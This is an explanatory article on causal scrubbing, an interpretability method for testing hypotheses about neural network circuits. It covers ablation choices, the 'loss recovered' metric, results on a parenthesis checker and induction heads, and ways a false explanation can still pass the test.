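Researchers can draw the graph G in any way that keeps its outputs the same. Redwood Research studied a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, and grouped the whole model into five nodes. Researchers can also split a node. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe splitting an activation into the part along one direction and the rest, to test whether only that direction matters. They consider this freedom to redraw the graph one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach.

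### From the output back to the inputs

Redwood Research illustrates the algorithm with a network that receives three numbers and has units A, B, C and D. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether at least one of them is. C is unimportant. The algorithm picks a random reference input, say (5, 6, 7), and works backwards from the output:

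1. The output depends on D. On the reference input, at least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3, so the algorithm picks another input for which this is true, such as (8, 0, 4). It now needs an activation of D that would suit this new input.
2. D depends on A, B and C. In (8, 0, 4) the first number is greater than 3, so A's activation can come from any input where that is so, such as (6, 1, 9). The second number is not greater than 3, so B's can come from, say, (7, 2, 5).
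3. C is unimportant, so its activation comes from a completely random input.
4. A receives all three numbers, but only the first is important. The algorithm keeps the 6 and takes the other two numbers from another random input. It does the same for B, keeping the 2.
5. The algorithm runs D on these activations, runs the rest of the network, and compares the output with the label of the reference input.

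D's activation now depends on pieces of five inputs, and neither (5, 6, 7) nor (8, 0, 4) is one of them. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still give a suitable answer for (5, 6, 7). The algorithm repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the loss.

When a node has several unimportant inputs, they all take their values from the same random example. Otherwise the result would depend on arbitrary choices in drawing the graph, such as whether an attention layer is one node or a separate node for each head.

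Causal scrubbing makes all its swaps in one run, which matters when a network has redundant parts. Suppose two units both carry the answer and the next layer needs only one of them. Swapping either unit alone doesn't hurt performance, so each looks unimportant. A hypothesis that neither matters would fail causal scrubbing, because the algorithm swaps both at once.

The algorithm swaps activations only between inputs that have exactly the same value of the feature, which limits what it can test. If the feature is continuous, perhaps no two inputs in the dataset share a value. The same can happen if the feature is very specific. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at three given positions and a particular last name right after each. Probably only one text on the web fits that description, so the algorithm could only replace the activation with itself, and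 the hypothesis would pass without being tested.

### Why the graph becomes a tree

One component often feeds several others. Suppose an attention head feeds two later components, P and Q, and the hypothesis is that P uses the head to detect whether the sentence is a question, while Q doesn't use it at all. P should receive the head's activation from another sentence that matches the original in being a question or not, and Q should receive it from a random sentence. An ordinary run can't supply both, because the head has only one activation on each input.

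The algorithm therefore treats every path from the input to the output separately, as if each had its own copy of the head and of everything before it. This unfolds the graph into a tree, with the output at the root and a copy of the input at the end of each branch. Swapping an activation is then the same as changing the inputs at the ends of the branches that feed into it.

The algorithm can require a lot of computation because it visits each important node once for every path from that node to the output, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation graph. In a transformer with 12 layers, each containing an attention layer and an MLP, information can pass through or bypass each of 24 components, which gives 2²⁴ paths, or about 17 million.

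Only important nodes multiply in this way, because one ordinary run gives the activations of the unimportant ones. A hypothesis with few important nodes is therefore still practical to test. The test of the most detailed hypothesis about the parentheses checker combined up to 51 inputs in a single run, 42 of them for one attention head.

### Loss recovered

Chan and colleagues measure the result as

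loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the intact model's average loss, and L_scrubbed is the average loss after the swaps. L_random is the average loss when each output is compared with the label of a randomly chosen input. A score of 100% means the swaps did not change the average loss, and 0% means L_scrubbed equals L_random. Scores can fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

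To score a hypothesis about the example network, let all eight inputs be equally likely, let the label be "x1 and x2", and let the loss be the squared difference between y and the label. The intact network is always right, so L_model = 0. With random pairing, the output is 1 a quarter of the time and so, independently, is the label. They disagree with probability

L_random = ¼ × ¾ + ¾ × ¼ = 0.375

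**Hypothesis: h1 carries "x1 and x2", and h2 is unimportant.** If the reference input is (1, 1, 0), h1's activation comes from (1, 1, 0) or (1, 1, 1), and is 0.5 either way. The activation of h2 comes from any of the eight inputs, but the network multiplies it by zero, so y = 1, which is correct. If x1 and x2 are not both 1 in the reference input, h1's activation comes from one of the six inputs where it is 0, so y = 0, which is also correct. L_scrubbed is therefore 0:

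loss recovered = (0.375 − 0) / (0.375 − 0) = 100%

**Hypothesis: h1 carries x1 alone, and h2 is unimportant.** Half the time, x1 is 0 in the reference input. The activation of h1 then comes from another input with x1 = 0, so y = 0, which is correct. The other half of the time, x1 is 1, and h1's activation comes from one of the four inputs with x1 = 1. The output is then 1 in half of these cases, depending on x2 in the new input. The label is also 1 in half of them, but it depends on x2 in the reference input, so the two disagree half the time:

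L_scrubbed = ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = 0.25

loss recovered = (0.375 − 0.25) / (0.375 − 0) = ⅓

Causal scrubbing shows that x1 alone does not account for what h1 contributes to the output, although probing might suggest that h1 represents x1. The best probe on the hidden layer predicts x1 correctly for six of the eight inputs. A high causal scrubbing score does not prove a hypothesis, however, because the method cannot reject every incorrect one. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives examples.

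### Zero, mean or resampling

Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, and resampling ablation, which causal scrubbing uses, replaces it with its value on another input.

Redwood Research defends resampling by arguing that a component can be unimportant even if later layers depend on its activation staying within its usual range of values, as long as they don't depend on which value it takes for which input. Resampling keeps the usual range and breaks the link with the input. Requiring the rest of the network to ignore the component completely would be less reasonable, because replacing its activation with a huge number would usually wreck the output.

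The team has three objections to zero and mean ablation. One is that these ablations can put the network in a state that never normally occurs. Suppose the threshold in h1 came from a unit u that is always 1, so that h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5u). This unit carries no information about the input, so resampling it changes nothing. But setting it to zero changes the outputs for the four combinations of x1 and x2 from 0, 0, 0 and 1 to 0, 2, 2 and 4. Mean ablation would be harmless here, but it can also produce unnatural values. In the example network, it would set h1 to 0.125, although h1 is normally always 0 or 0.5.

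Another objection is that the effects on measured performance are unpredictable. The table shows what happens under the false hypothesis that h1 is unimportant.

| Replacement for h1 | Output y | Average loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | always 0 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Mean | always 0.25 | 0.1875 | 50% |
| Value on a random input | 0 or 1, unrelated to the label | 0.375 | 0% |

Since only h1 contributes to this network's output, only the last score seems right. The others are higher because a constant guess has a lower squared error here than a random one.

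This comparison is a little unfair to mean ablation, because the 0% point comes from random pairing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation with the same form of formula, but sets 0% at the model's performance with every component mean-ablated. On that scale, mean-ablating h1 also scores 0%. But the hypothesis that h1 carries only x1, which has a loss of 0.25, would score (0.1875 − 0.25) / 0.1875, or −33%, instead of +33%. Percentages from studies that use different zero points are not comparable.

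Replacing a component's output with a constant also removes variation the model may depend on. Suppose a network has learned to use a backup component whenever the main one outputs zero, as might happen if training randomly switched components off. Setting the main component's output to zero activates the backup, so performance barely falls and the main component looks unimportant. With resampling, the main component outputs a normal value that is wrong for this input, so the backup stays inactive and performance falls.

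### OpenAI's case for mean ablation

Despite these objections, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI used mean ablation in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They hoped networks with so few connections would be easier to understand. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they searched for the smallest circuit (set of connected parts) that could do the task with every other part fixed at its mean activation.

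One study of neural network circuits took much of its approach from causal scrubbing, but the researchers acknowledge that their circuits do not fully meet its standard. In early experiments, replacing the supposedly irrelevant parts with values from random inputs was a much harder test to pass than mean ablation. Causal scrubbing also requires important activations with the same meaning to be interchangeable. To explore this, the researchers forced each part of a circuit to take only two values, which preserved performance on some tasks but not others. Two values may be too few in some cases, since one part of the circuit for matching brackets had three meaningful levels: outside any list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list.

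In response to Redwood's objections, Gao and colleagues argue that unnatural activations matter only if the circuit depends on parts that are supposed to be irrelevant. In that case, these activations should hurt performance much more often than they help, so they are unlikely to make a circuit look better on average. To guard against the problem of missing variation, they also removed each circuit from the intact model and confirmed that performance on the task collapsed.

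The first two replies are reasonable for their search, which has to keep adding parts until the circuit performs well enough. The third is weaker, and they say that the check reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the task in the backup example also needs a third component. A circuit made of the backup and the third component could work well with the main component fixed at a mean of zero. Removing this circuit from the intact model would also ruin performance, because the third component would be missing. The circuit would pass both tests, even though the intact model normally uses the main component instead of the backup.

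Gao and colleagues also argue that mean ablation finds more complete circuits than swapping activations between paired prompts. In one of their tasks, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair differ in the variable's type but use the same name, so swapping activations never changes the name. A circuit could therefore leave out the part that copies the name and still score well. This is a good argument against paired swaps, but it mostly doesn't apply to causal scrubbing, because a random input from the whole dataset would usually contain a different name.

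### How much the choice changes results

Both *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) cite a 2024 finding by Miller and colleagues that a circuit's faithfulness score can change substantially with the ablation method. The size of the effect seems to vary widely between experiments.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures how well methods find the backup heads in GPT-2 Small for the task with Mary and John. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.603 when the replacement values were zeros, 0.753 with means, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.699 with random noise of the usual mean and spread. The paper's own method scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four replacements, so the choice of replacement affected it much less.

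Researchers can compare removing a circuit with removing a *matched control*, a random set of parts of the same number and type, just as Elazar and colleagues compared their deletions with the removal of random directions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used such controls for six tasks and five language models, and ran the main experiments with both zero and mean ablation. The accuracy drops under the two types of ablation had a correlation of 0.97. With one circuit-finding method, removing the circuit reduced accuracy more than removing the control did, by an average of 0.56 of the model's original accuracy under zero ablation and 0.59 under mean ablation. With another method, the differences were 0.11 and 0.14, so the circuit-finding method mattered much more than the replacement value.

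The main conclusion also held under both. When circuits consisted of attention heads and MLPs, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. The study did not test resampling. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used resampling and compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Every circuit outperformed all of its random sets.

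Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that where researchers put the zeros in the network also matters. The model was again GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads, and its task was to continue a repeated list of four words. An existing piece of code put the zeros after the step that mixes the heads' outputs, so it removed part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. When Huang put the zeros before that step, the heads' new importance scores had a correlation of only 0.057 with the old ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

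Huang chose the top five heads using half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws matched the chosen heads. But when Huang tested whether the heads mattered more for copying words than for arithmetic, about 8% of random draws showed at least as large a difference, and 27% did in a larger run. The controls therefore support the claim that these heads affect copying, but not that they are specific to it. Huang used only zero ablation and acknowledges that the unnatural activations it produces may cause some of the effect.

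Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer an explanation of why replacements can give different results. They pair each true statement with a false version that differs in only one detail, and record a neuron's activation on both. If a is the activation on the statement under test and a′ the activation on its partner, replacing a with the value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2

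A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 substitutes the partner's activation. Suppose the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which pushes the model further towards "false" than the false statement does. If the activations are 2.2 and 1.8, setting it to zero gives a dose of −10. Replacing the activation with a dataset mean of 2.5 would give a dose of 0.5 for the first pair and 2.5 for the second. With resampling, the dose depends on which input supplies the replacement.

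In four language models, Ahmad and colleagues found that 68 of 81 later directions responded to the dose at a reliable and roughly constant rate for doses between −1 and 1. The apparent size of an effect therefore depends on a dose that the experimenter did not choose. This matters less for a component that carries nothing relevant, because swapping in any of its natural values should leave the output unchanged. But if the swaps do change the output, the size of the change depends partly on which inputs supply the replacements.

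## What causal scrubbing found, and what a partial score means

Redwood Research first applied causal scrubbing to two small transformers. One checks whether parentheses balance, and the team had already worked out an explanation of it using other methods. The other is a language model with a type of attention head that researchers thought they understood well. In both cases, the existing explanation captured part of the mechanism but missed much of it.

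### The parenthesis checker

A sequence of parentheses is balanced if it passes two tests. The counting test requires as many opening parentheses as closing ones. The nesting test requires that the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones when the sequence is read from the right. "(())" passes both tests. "())(" passes the counting test but fails the nesting test, because its last parenthesis is an opening one.

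The transformer has three layers with two attention heads each, and it classifies random sequences of up to 40 parentheses with 99.99% accuracy. The hypothesis made three claims:

1. Only three heads send important information directly to the output. Two counting heads check that the numbers are equal and that the first parenthesis is an opening one, and one nesting head applies the nesting test.
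2. The counting heads depend only on the activations at the first parenthesis. What matters there is the parenthesis itself and the output of a first-layer head that computes the proportion of opening parentheses.
3. The nesting head depends on the activations at every position, and what matters at each position is whether the sequence passes the nesting test there.

| Claims tested | Loss recovered |
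|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

The first claim originally left out the check on the first parenthesis. It scored 88%, which gave no indication that a piece was missing. The check is redundant, because any sequence that starts with a closing parenthesis also fails one of the other tests. But the network performs it, and adding it to the claim raised the score to 93%.

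A high score also doesn't support every part of a hypothesis equally. When the team gave the counting heads the first-layer head's output on a random sequence, the score for claims 1 and 2 fell only from 88% to 84%, so the proposed role of that head accounts for four percentage points.

The third claim was hard to satisfy because the nesting head outputs "unbalanced" if the activations at any position indicate a failure. Causal scrubbing takes each position's activations from a different sequence, so there are up to 40 chances of a false alarm. If each position had only a 2% chance of one, 40 positions would have a 55% chance of producing at least one. The first version of the claim scored 77%, and the scrubbed network classified far too many balanced sequences as unbalanced. The team had assumed that the first-layer head counted only parentheses from the current position onwards, but it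 also gave some weight to earlier ones. Accounting for those earlier parentheses raised the score to 84%.

### Induction heads

If a story mentions "Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", a language model can predict "ley" by finding the earlier "Durs" and copying what came next. Elhage and colleagues traced this ability to attention heads they called induction heads.

The explanation depends on how an attention head weights different positions. At the position where the model is predicting the next token, the head computes a list of numbers called a query. At every position up to that point, it computes a key and a value. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that position's value.

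The name "Dursley" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". On the standard account, the model completes it in three steps:

1. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, copies information about each token to the next position. The position of the first "ley" now carries the information that "urs" came before it.
2. At the second "urs", an induction head in the second layer forms a query for "urs", which matches the key at "ley".
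3. The value at that position represents "ley", so the head raises the probability of "ley" as the next token.

Redwood Research tested this account on a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. They identified two induction heads and measured the loss only after tokens where repeating an earlier pattern tends to help. If the account is right, these heads' queries and values should depend only on the token embeddings, and their keys only on what the previous-token head copies from the preceding token. They replaced everything else that feeds into the queries, keys or values with activations from another text.

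| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the typical effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Adds the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Says what three of those heads do for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

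The standard account leaves out most of the first layer. But first-layer heads often give weight to the current token, which changes how the residual stream represents it, and the induction heads may have learned to use the altered version. The second hypothesis therefore includes all the first-layer heads. The weights these heads give to each position still come from another text, so the hypothesis includes only their typical effect. Including these heads raised the joint score from 35% to 62%.

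The next hypothesis lets the queries and keys depend on the current token and the two before it. An earlier "urs" is a better match for the current one if "D" came before both, and the induction heads seem to use such longer matches. The score rose to 76%.

The remaining problem was that some first-layer heads attend to every copy of the current token. In an article that repeats "Democratic", such a head attends to every occurrence of the word, so attention weights taken from another text would fall in the wrong places. When the team let three of these heads and the previous-token head run normally, the score rose to 91%, but the hypothesis then contained very little about what those four heads do.

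The team therefore made the more specific claim that, for the queries, the three copy-finding heads should behave as if they gave all their weight to the current token. A first-layer head receives only token embeddings, so it gets the same information from another copy of a word as from the current one. The team kept the part of the heads' output that comes from the current token, took the rest from another text, and went back to the stricter treatment of the keys. The result was 86%, which they preferred to the 91% from the vaguer claim. Describing some of the previous-token head's exceptions, such as its unusual behaviour after quotation marks, later raised the score to 89%.

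### Why joint and specific tests score lower

Testing the queries separately leaves the keys and values intact, while the joint test damages all three at once. An induction head needs a good query and a good key to find the right position, and then it has to copy the right value.

Multiplying the separate scores gives a good estimate of the joint one. For the standard account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 36%, and the measured score was 35%. The products for the other four rows are 63%, 77%, 92% and 86%, all within two points of the measurements. The replacements behave as if each preserved a fixed share of the benefit remaining after the others. This isn't a general rule, and it fails when one unit can compensate for the loss of another.

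In the parenthesis checker, claims 1 and 2 together fell 12 points short of 100%, and claims 1 and 3 together fell 16 points short. All three together fell 28 points short, which is the sum of those two shortfalls.

More specific hypotheses usually score lower because they allow more swaps, often several layers deep, and each swap may expose an error. Someone could claim only that the parenthesis checker's output indicates whether the sequence balances. Causal scrubbing would swap outputs only among balanced sequences or among unbalanced ones, so the hypothesis would score 100% but explain nothing about how the network works. A score is therefore hard to judge without knowing how specific the hypothesis is.

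The one exception was a more specific hypothesis that raised the score from 77% to 84%. The team split the nesting head's input at each position into parts and claimed that each part separately carried the result of the nesting test. The score rose because taking the parts from different sequences diluted some of the false alarms. The team did not count this as an improvement, because the new hypothesis also implies that taking all the parts from one sequence should be harmless, and that test had scored 77%.

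### What 35% or 72% means

The 0% point differs between the two studies. For the parenthesis checker, it is 4.30, the loss when the network's outputs are randomly paired with labels. For the induction heads, it is 0.213, the loss when only those two heads receive another text and the rest of the model runs normally. The intact model's loss was 0.160, so the 35% is a share of the 0.053 difference that the two heads make.

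The same result would look excellent if the zero point were instead the loss from randomly pairing the language model's outputs with next tokens. If that loss were 5, the standard account would score 99.3%. That score would mean little, because giving the induction heads an unrelated text would already score 98.9%.

A different problem with the parenthesis checker's 72% is that a program that ignored its input could score higher. The scrubbed network's loss was 1.22. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, so a program that always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.573, or a score of 87% on the same scale. A constant guess also outscored a partly correct hypothesis in the example network.

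Redwood Research chose this zero point knowing that an uninformed but cautious guess would beat it, because they wanted to explain why the model makes the guesses it does. A scrubbed network also stays about as confident as the original, and the loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The team expected that adjusting the scrubbed network's confidence would make it much better than a constant guess. In one result that supports this, scrubbing with a version of the hypothesis containing claims 1 and 2 gave a loss of 0.56, hardly better than the constant guess, but the network still classified 87% of sequences correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

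So neither percentage measures how much of the mechanism researchers have understood. Redwood Research calls loss recovered "not very meaningful as a fraction" and uses it mainly to compare hypotheses. Even in these comparisons, hypotheses with different errors can get the same score. In the example network, the hypothesis that h1 carries only x1 and the hypothesis that it carries only x2 both score one third.

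A few months later, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, wrote in a comment on Redwood Research's original post that he had been substantially mistaken to think he understood such scores. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," he wrote. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct. He thought explanations with lower scores might be good enough for practical purposes or so incomplete as to be basically useless.

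A comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* suggests treating the method as a way to compute what a hypothesis predicts. On this reading, the full hypothesis about the parenthesis checker predicts a loss of 1.22, while the actual loss is 0.0003. The gap shows that the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete, but not whether the error matters for a given purpose.

Shlegeris therefore proposed judging explanations by *downstream tasks*, meaning what people could do with them. An explanation might help someone construct inputs that fool the model, or tell when the model is using one mechanism rather than another. Researchers could still use loss recovered as a target when searching for explanations. He compared this to training language models to predict web text and then judging them by how useful they are.

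Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Othello study that used relative labels, liked the method but worried that it set the bar too high for what counts as a genuine circuit. But Shlegeris argued in a later review of the work for Redwood Research that the method makes explanations look bad because they are unimpressive.

Both positions have some merit, because a circuit can exist without fully explaining the behaviour. The path through the previous-token head accounts for about a third of the two induction heads' measured benefit. The low score for the standard account is consistent with that path being real, but it refutes the claim that the path is the whole explanation. Researchers who want to make that claim can't reasonably object to a test of it.

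In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (January 2026), Shlegeris and Greenblatt say that researchers often show by intervention that a mechanism affects a behaviour, then present it as the explanation without asking how much of the behaviour it accounts for. Greenblatt had tried to find out how language models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". He picked this task because it mattered a lot to the models' loss, not because it looked easy to explain. He found many small rules of thumb, with corrections on top of them, and no simple way to summarise them. If larger models work like this too, a simple explanation of a typical behaviour will usually get a low score.

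### Use of the method since 2022

Few groups have adopted causal scrubbing. In the review, Shlegeris gives three reasons: the method is fairly annoying to implement, researchers have little incentive to use a test that makes their explanations look bad, and the field pays little attention to whether explanations are faithful. A reply to the review lists several uses on very small models, including one where an explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic held up quite well. The method also inspired ACDC, which automatically searches a network for the connections a task needs. Redwood Research gave up interpretability a few months after publishing the method, partly because of the low scores.

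In OpenAI's later weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues found circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar overall loss, for the same task performance. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP produces two signals at the opening quotation mark, one that indicates its position and one that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type to the place where the model must close the string.

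Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list of numbers with one bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this explanation is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and cause the model to close a simple list with two. Both failures occurred in the complete model, and the first also occurred in ordinary transformers of similar ability.

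The bracket circuit therefore passes one of the downstream tests Shlegeris suggested, although the circuits as a group don't meet causal scrubbing's standard. This is good evidence that an explanation can be useful before it is complete. But Gao and colleagues studied only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and they think some form of causal scrubbing will eventually be necessary for full confidence. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so they don't expect to build leading models this way.

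In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) points out that researchers usually report the result of an intervention experiment as a single number from a limited sample. They may also check the score as it comes in and stop when it looks good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals invalid. Asiaee provides intervals that remain valid however often researchers check the score. They remain valid even if researchers sample more from cases where the explanation seems to fail, provided they weight the results to correct for this.

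For a score between 0 and 1 and a sample size fixed in advance, the number of runs that guarantees a margin of error ε with confidence 1 − δ is

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A margin of two percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 4,600 runs. Redwood Research used 2,000 for each parenthesis experiment. That would give a margin of about three points for the scrubbed network's accuracy. The formula does not apply directly to loss recovered, because the underlying loss has no upper limit.

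Asiaee also requires researchers to state which inputs and interventions a score averages over. Swapping each part of an explanation with 10% probability is a much milder test than swapping each with 50% probability, and the two can give different scores for the same explanation. A narrow interval shows that repeating the experiment would give a similar score, but not how much of the mechanism a score of 72% leaves out.

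## How a false explanation can pass causal scrubbing

In a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one of the method's developers explained why even a score of 100% does not prove a hypothesis: "False hypotheses can make true predictions." Causal scrubbing tests the prediction that the permitted swaps will not change the network's average loss. If the loss stays the same, the hypothesis may be right, or it may be wrong in a way the swaps could not expose.

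This is a reasonable defence, since the same is true of any experiment. But a passing score is weaker evidence when the prediction was unlikely to fail, and some false hypotheses make predictions that are very unlikely to fail.

In simpler cases the method works as intended. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested 24 hypotheses about the fixed order in which a program adds four digits. The correct hypothesis had a scrubbed loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for random labels, and the loss rose as hypotheses got more of the additions wrong.

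### Correlated features

On all eight inputs to the example network, the false hypothesis that h1 carries x1 alone scores one third. Suppose the dataset contains only the four inputs where x1 equals x2. In these, x1 is 1 exactly when "x1 and x2" is 1, so swapping h1 between inputs with the same x1 never changes its value. L_scrubbed is 0. L_random is 0.5, because the output and the label are each 1 half the time:

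loss recovered = (0.5 − 0) / (0.5 − 0) = 100%

The network still needs x2, but the data no longer include a case where this shows.

The result also depends on how the researcher draws the graph. Suppose x1 and x2 are separate nodes, and the hypothesis is that only x1 matters to h1. The algorithm keeps x1 and takes x2 from another random input, which sometimes produces (1, 0). When x1 is 1, the output is wrong half the time, so L_scrubbed is 0.25 and the score falls to 50%. Scrubbing this graph reveals the error, but only by running the network on inputs that never occur in the data. Failure on those inputs counts against an explanation only if it was meant to cover them.

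### Claims that are too vague or too cautious

If the hypothesis is that one part of a network sorts a list, causal scrubbing can confirm at most that this part gives the same results as sorting. Quicksort and mergesort produce identical results by different procedures, so either would pass. A researcher who has quicksort in mind may easily mistake the score for evidence of it. To test for quicksort, the researcher would have to include its intermediate steps as separate nodes in the hypothesis, and a network that used mergesort should then fail.

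*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* demonstrated this with a program that computed a yes-or-no answer from a pair of numbers between 1 and 9, and a hypothesis that described a different calculation. The scrubbed loss was 0, compared with 0.49 for random labels. A commenter pointed out that the two calculations agree only when both numbers have the same sign, so an explanation that passed on this dataset could fail on another.

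Causal scrubbing lets researchers redraw the network's graph as any other graph that computes the same outputs. In an extreme case, if a network is always right, its loss is always zero, so a graph that ends in the loss can be replaced with the constant 0. Testing the new graph would reveal nothing about the network.

A hypothesis can also pass because it permits no swaps. For example, the claim that h1 and h2 each carry the whole input scores 100% because all eight inputs are different. In general, causal scrubbing lowers a hypothesis's score for treating activations as interchangeable when they aren't, but not for treating irrelevant activations as important. The claim that the output depends on h2 is false, yet adding it to a correct hypothesis does not lower the score.

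### Errors that cancel

Causal scrubbing usually compares average losses. If swapping in activations from other inputs makes a network do better on some inputs and worse on others, the average may not change, and a false explanation can then pass.

In one example from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, the inputs are pairs of bits and the label is their exclusive or, but the network returns the first bit. It is wrong half the time, so its mean absolute error is 0.5. The false hypothesis is that the network returns the second bit. The swaps keep the second bit but may change the first, which corrects some answers and makes others wrong. These changes cancel out on average, so the false hypothesis passes. The measured loss after scrubbing was 0.51, and sampling noise accounts for the difference from 0.5.

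The write-up counts this as 100% of the loss recovered. But random labels also give a loss of 0.5, so the network had no performance to explain, and the score is undefined because the formula becomes 0/0.

A second example is more convincing. The network adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always −1 or 1, and then wrongly adds 2. Its error is always 2, while random labels give an average error of 6. The false hypothesis is that the network ignores the last number. When scrubbing replaces that number at random, the error becomes 0 a quarter of the time, becomes 4 a quarter of the time, and otherwise stays at 2. The average is still 2:

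loss recovered = (6 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 100%

The choice of loss matters here. With squared errors, the average would have risen from 4 to 6 and exposed the mistake.

Cancellation requires a network that makes errors, because a loss of zero can't improve. It therefore can't happen in the original example network, but it can happen in language models.

Omitting an inhibitory circuit, one that pushes against the right answer, can have the same effect. Add a unit g to the example network with the same activation as h1 and an output weight of −1:

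y = 2·h1 + 0·h2 − g

When x1 and x2 are both 1, the output is now 0.5 instead of 1, so the average squared error is ¼ × 0.25 = 0.0625. Suppose the hypothesis is that h1 carries "x1 and x2" and nothing else matters. Scrubbing replaces g's value with its value on a random input, which is 0.5 a quarter of the time. For any reference input, the output is therefore 0.5 too low a quarter of the time and correct otherwise. The average squared error is again 0.0625, so the hypothesis scores 100%, even though it leaves out g, which halves every nonzero output.

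Scrubbing can even make a network appear to perform better than it does. Suppose a network has to guess an unpredictable bit. In easy rounds it gains 2 points for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. In hard rounds it gains 10 or loses 20. It can also abstain for 0 points. Its best strategy is therefore to guess in easy rounds and abstain in hard ones, and it does this. If the two kinds of round are equally common, it averages 0.25 points per round.

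The false hypothesis is that the network's output in hard rounds is the correct bit. If the correct bit in a hard round is 1, the algorithm may replace the network's output with one from any round where the hypothesis gives 1. Half of these are easy rounds in which the network guessed 1. The scrubbed network therefore answers half of the hard rounds, always correctly, and its average rises to 2.625 points. The correct answers come from the hypothesis, which determines the swaps.

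### Interchange interventions

Atticus Geiger and other developers of DAS use a related test called *interchange interventions*. The researcher patches activations from one or more source inputs into a run on a base input, makes the matching changes in the interpretation graph, and checks whether the graph and the network still give the same output. The proportion of trials in which the two outputs agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

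The graph therefore has to predict how the output will change, whereas every swap in causal scrubbing leaves the graph's values unchanged.

This difference lets interchange interventions expose some false hypotheses that permit no swaps. Suppose the hypothesis is that h1 and h2 both carry the whole input, and that the network computes "x1 and x2" from h2. It scores 100% under causal scrubbing. But if an interchange intervention uses (0, 0, 0) as the base and (1, 1, 0) as the source, and replaces only h2, the graph predicts an output of 1 while the network still outputs 0. Comparing outputs one trial at a time also prevents cancellation. The "exclusive or" hypothesis fails on the input 01 even without a swap, because the graph outputs 1 and the network outputs 0.

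Other hypotheses pass interchange interventions but fail causal scrubbing. Suppose a network has five identical units that each check whether a number is between 5 and 10, and it outputs the majority answer. The false hypothesis is that two units check only whether the number is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, one checks both, and the network outputs "yes" if at least four of these checks pass. Early versions of interchange interventions replaced one activation at a time. Because all five units agree, changing one unit's answer can't change the majority. The output predicted by the hypothesis doesn't change either, so the hypothesis passes every trial.

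Causal scrubbing replaces all five activations at once. Suppose the dataset contains the numbers 1, 7 and 18, and the reference input is 7. Each of the first two units may receive its activation from 7 or 18, and each of the next two from 1 or 7. The network then outputs "yes" only 11 times in 16, so the hypothesis fails. It also fails under later versions of interchange interventions, which replace several activations together. Causal scrubbing can still combine values from more inputs than ordinary swaps allow, because it unfolds the graph into a tree.

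Both methods can miss an error that doesn't affect the output. One example is the false claim that h2 carries "x1 or x2", in a graph whose output doesn't depend on that value. Swapping h2 changes neither the graph's output nor the network's, so the claim passes both tests. A probe on h2 would reveal the error, because h2 equals x3. A stricter test could require that each activation determine the value the graph assigns to it.

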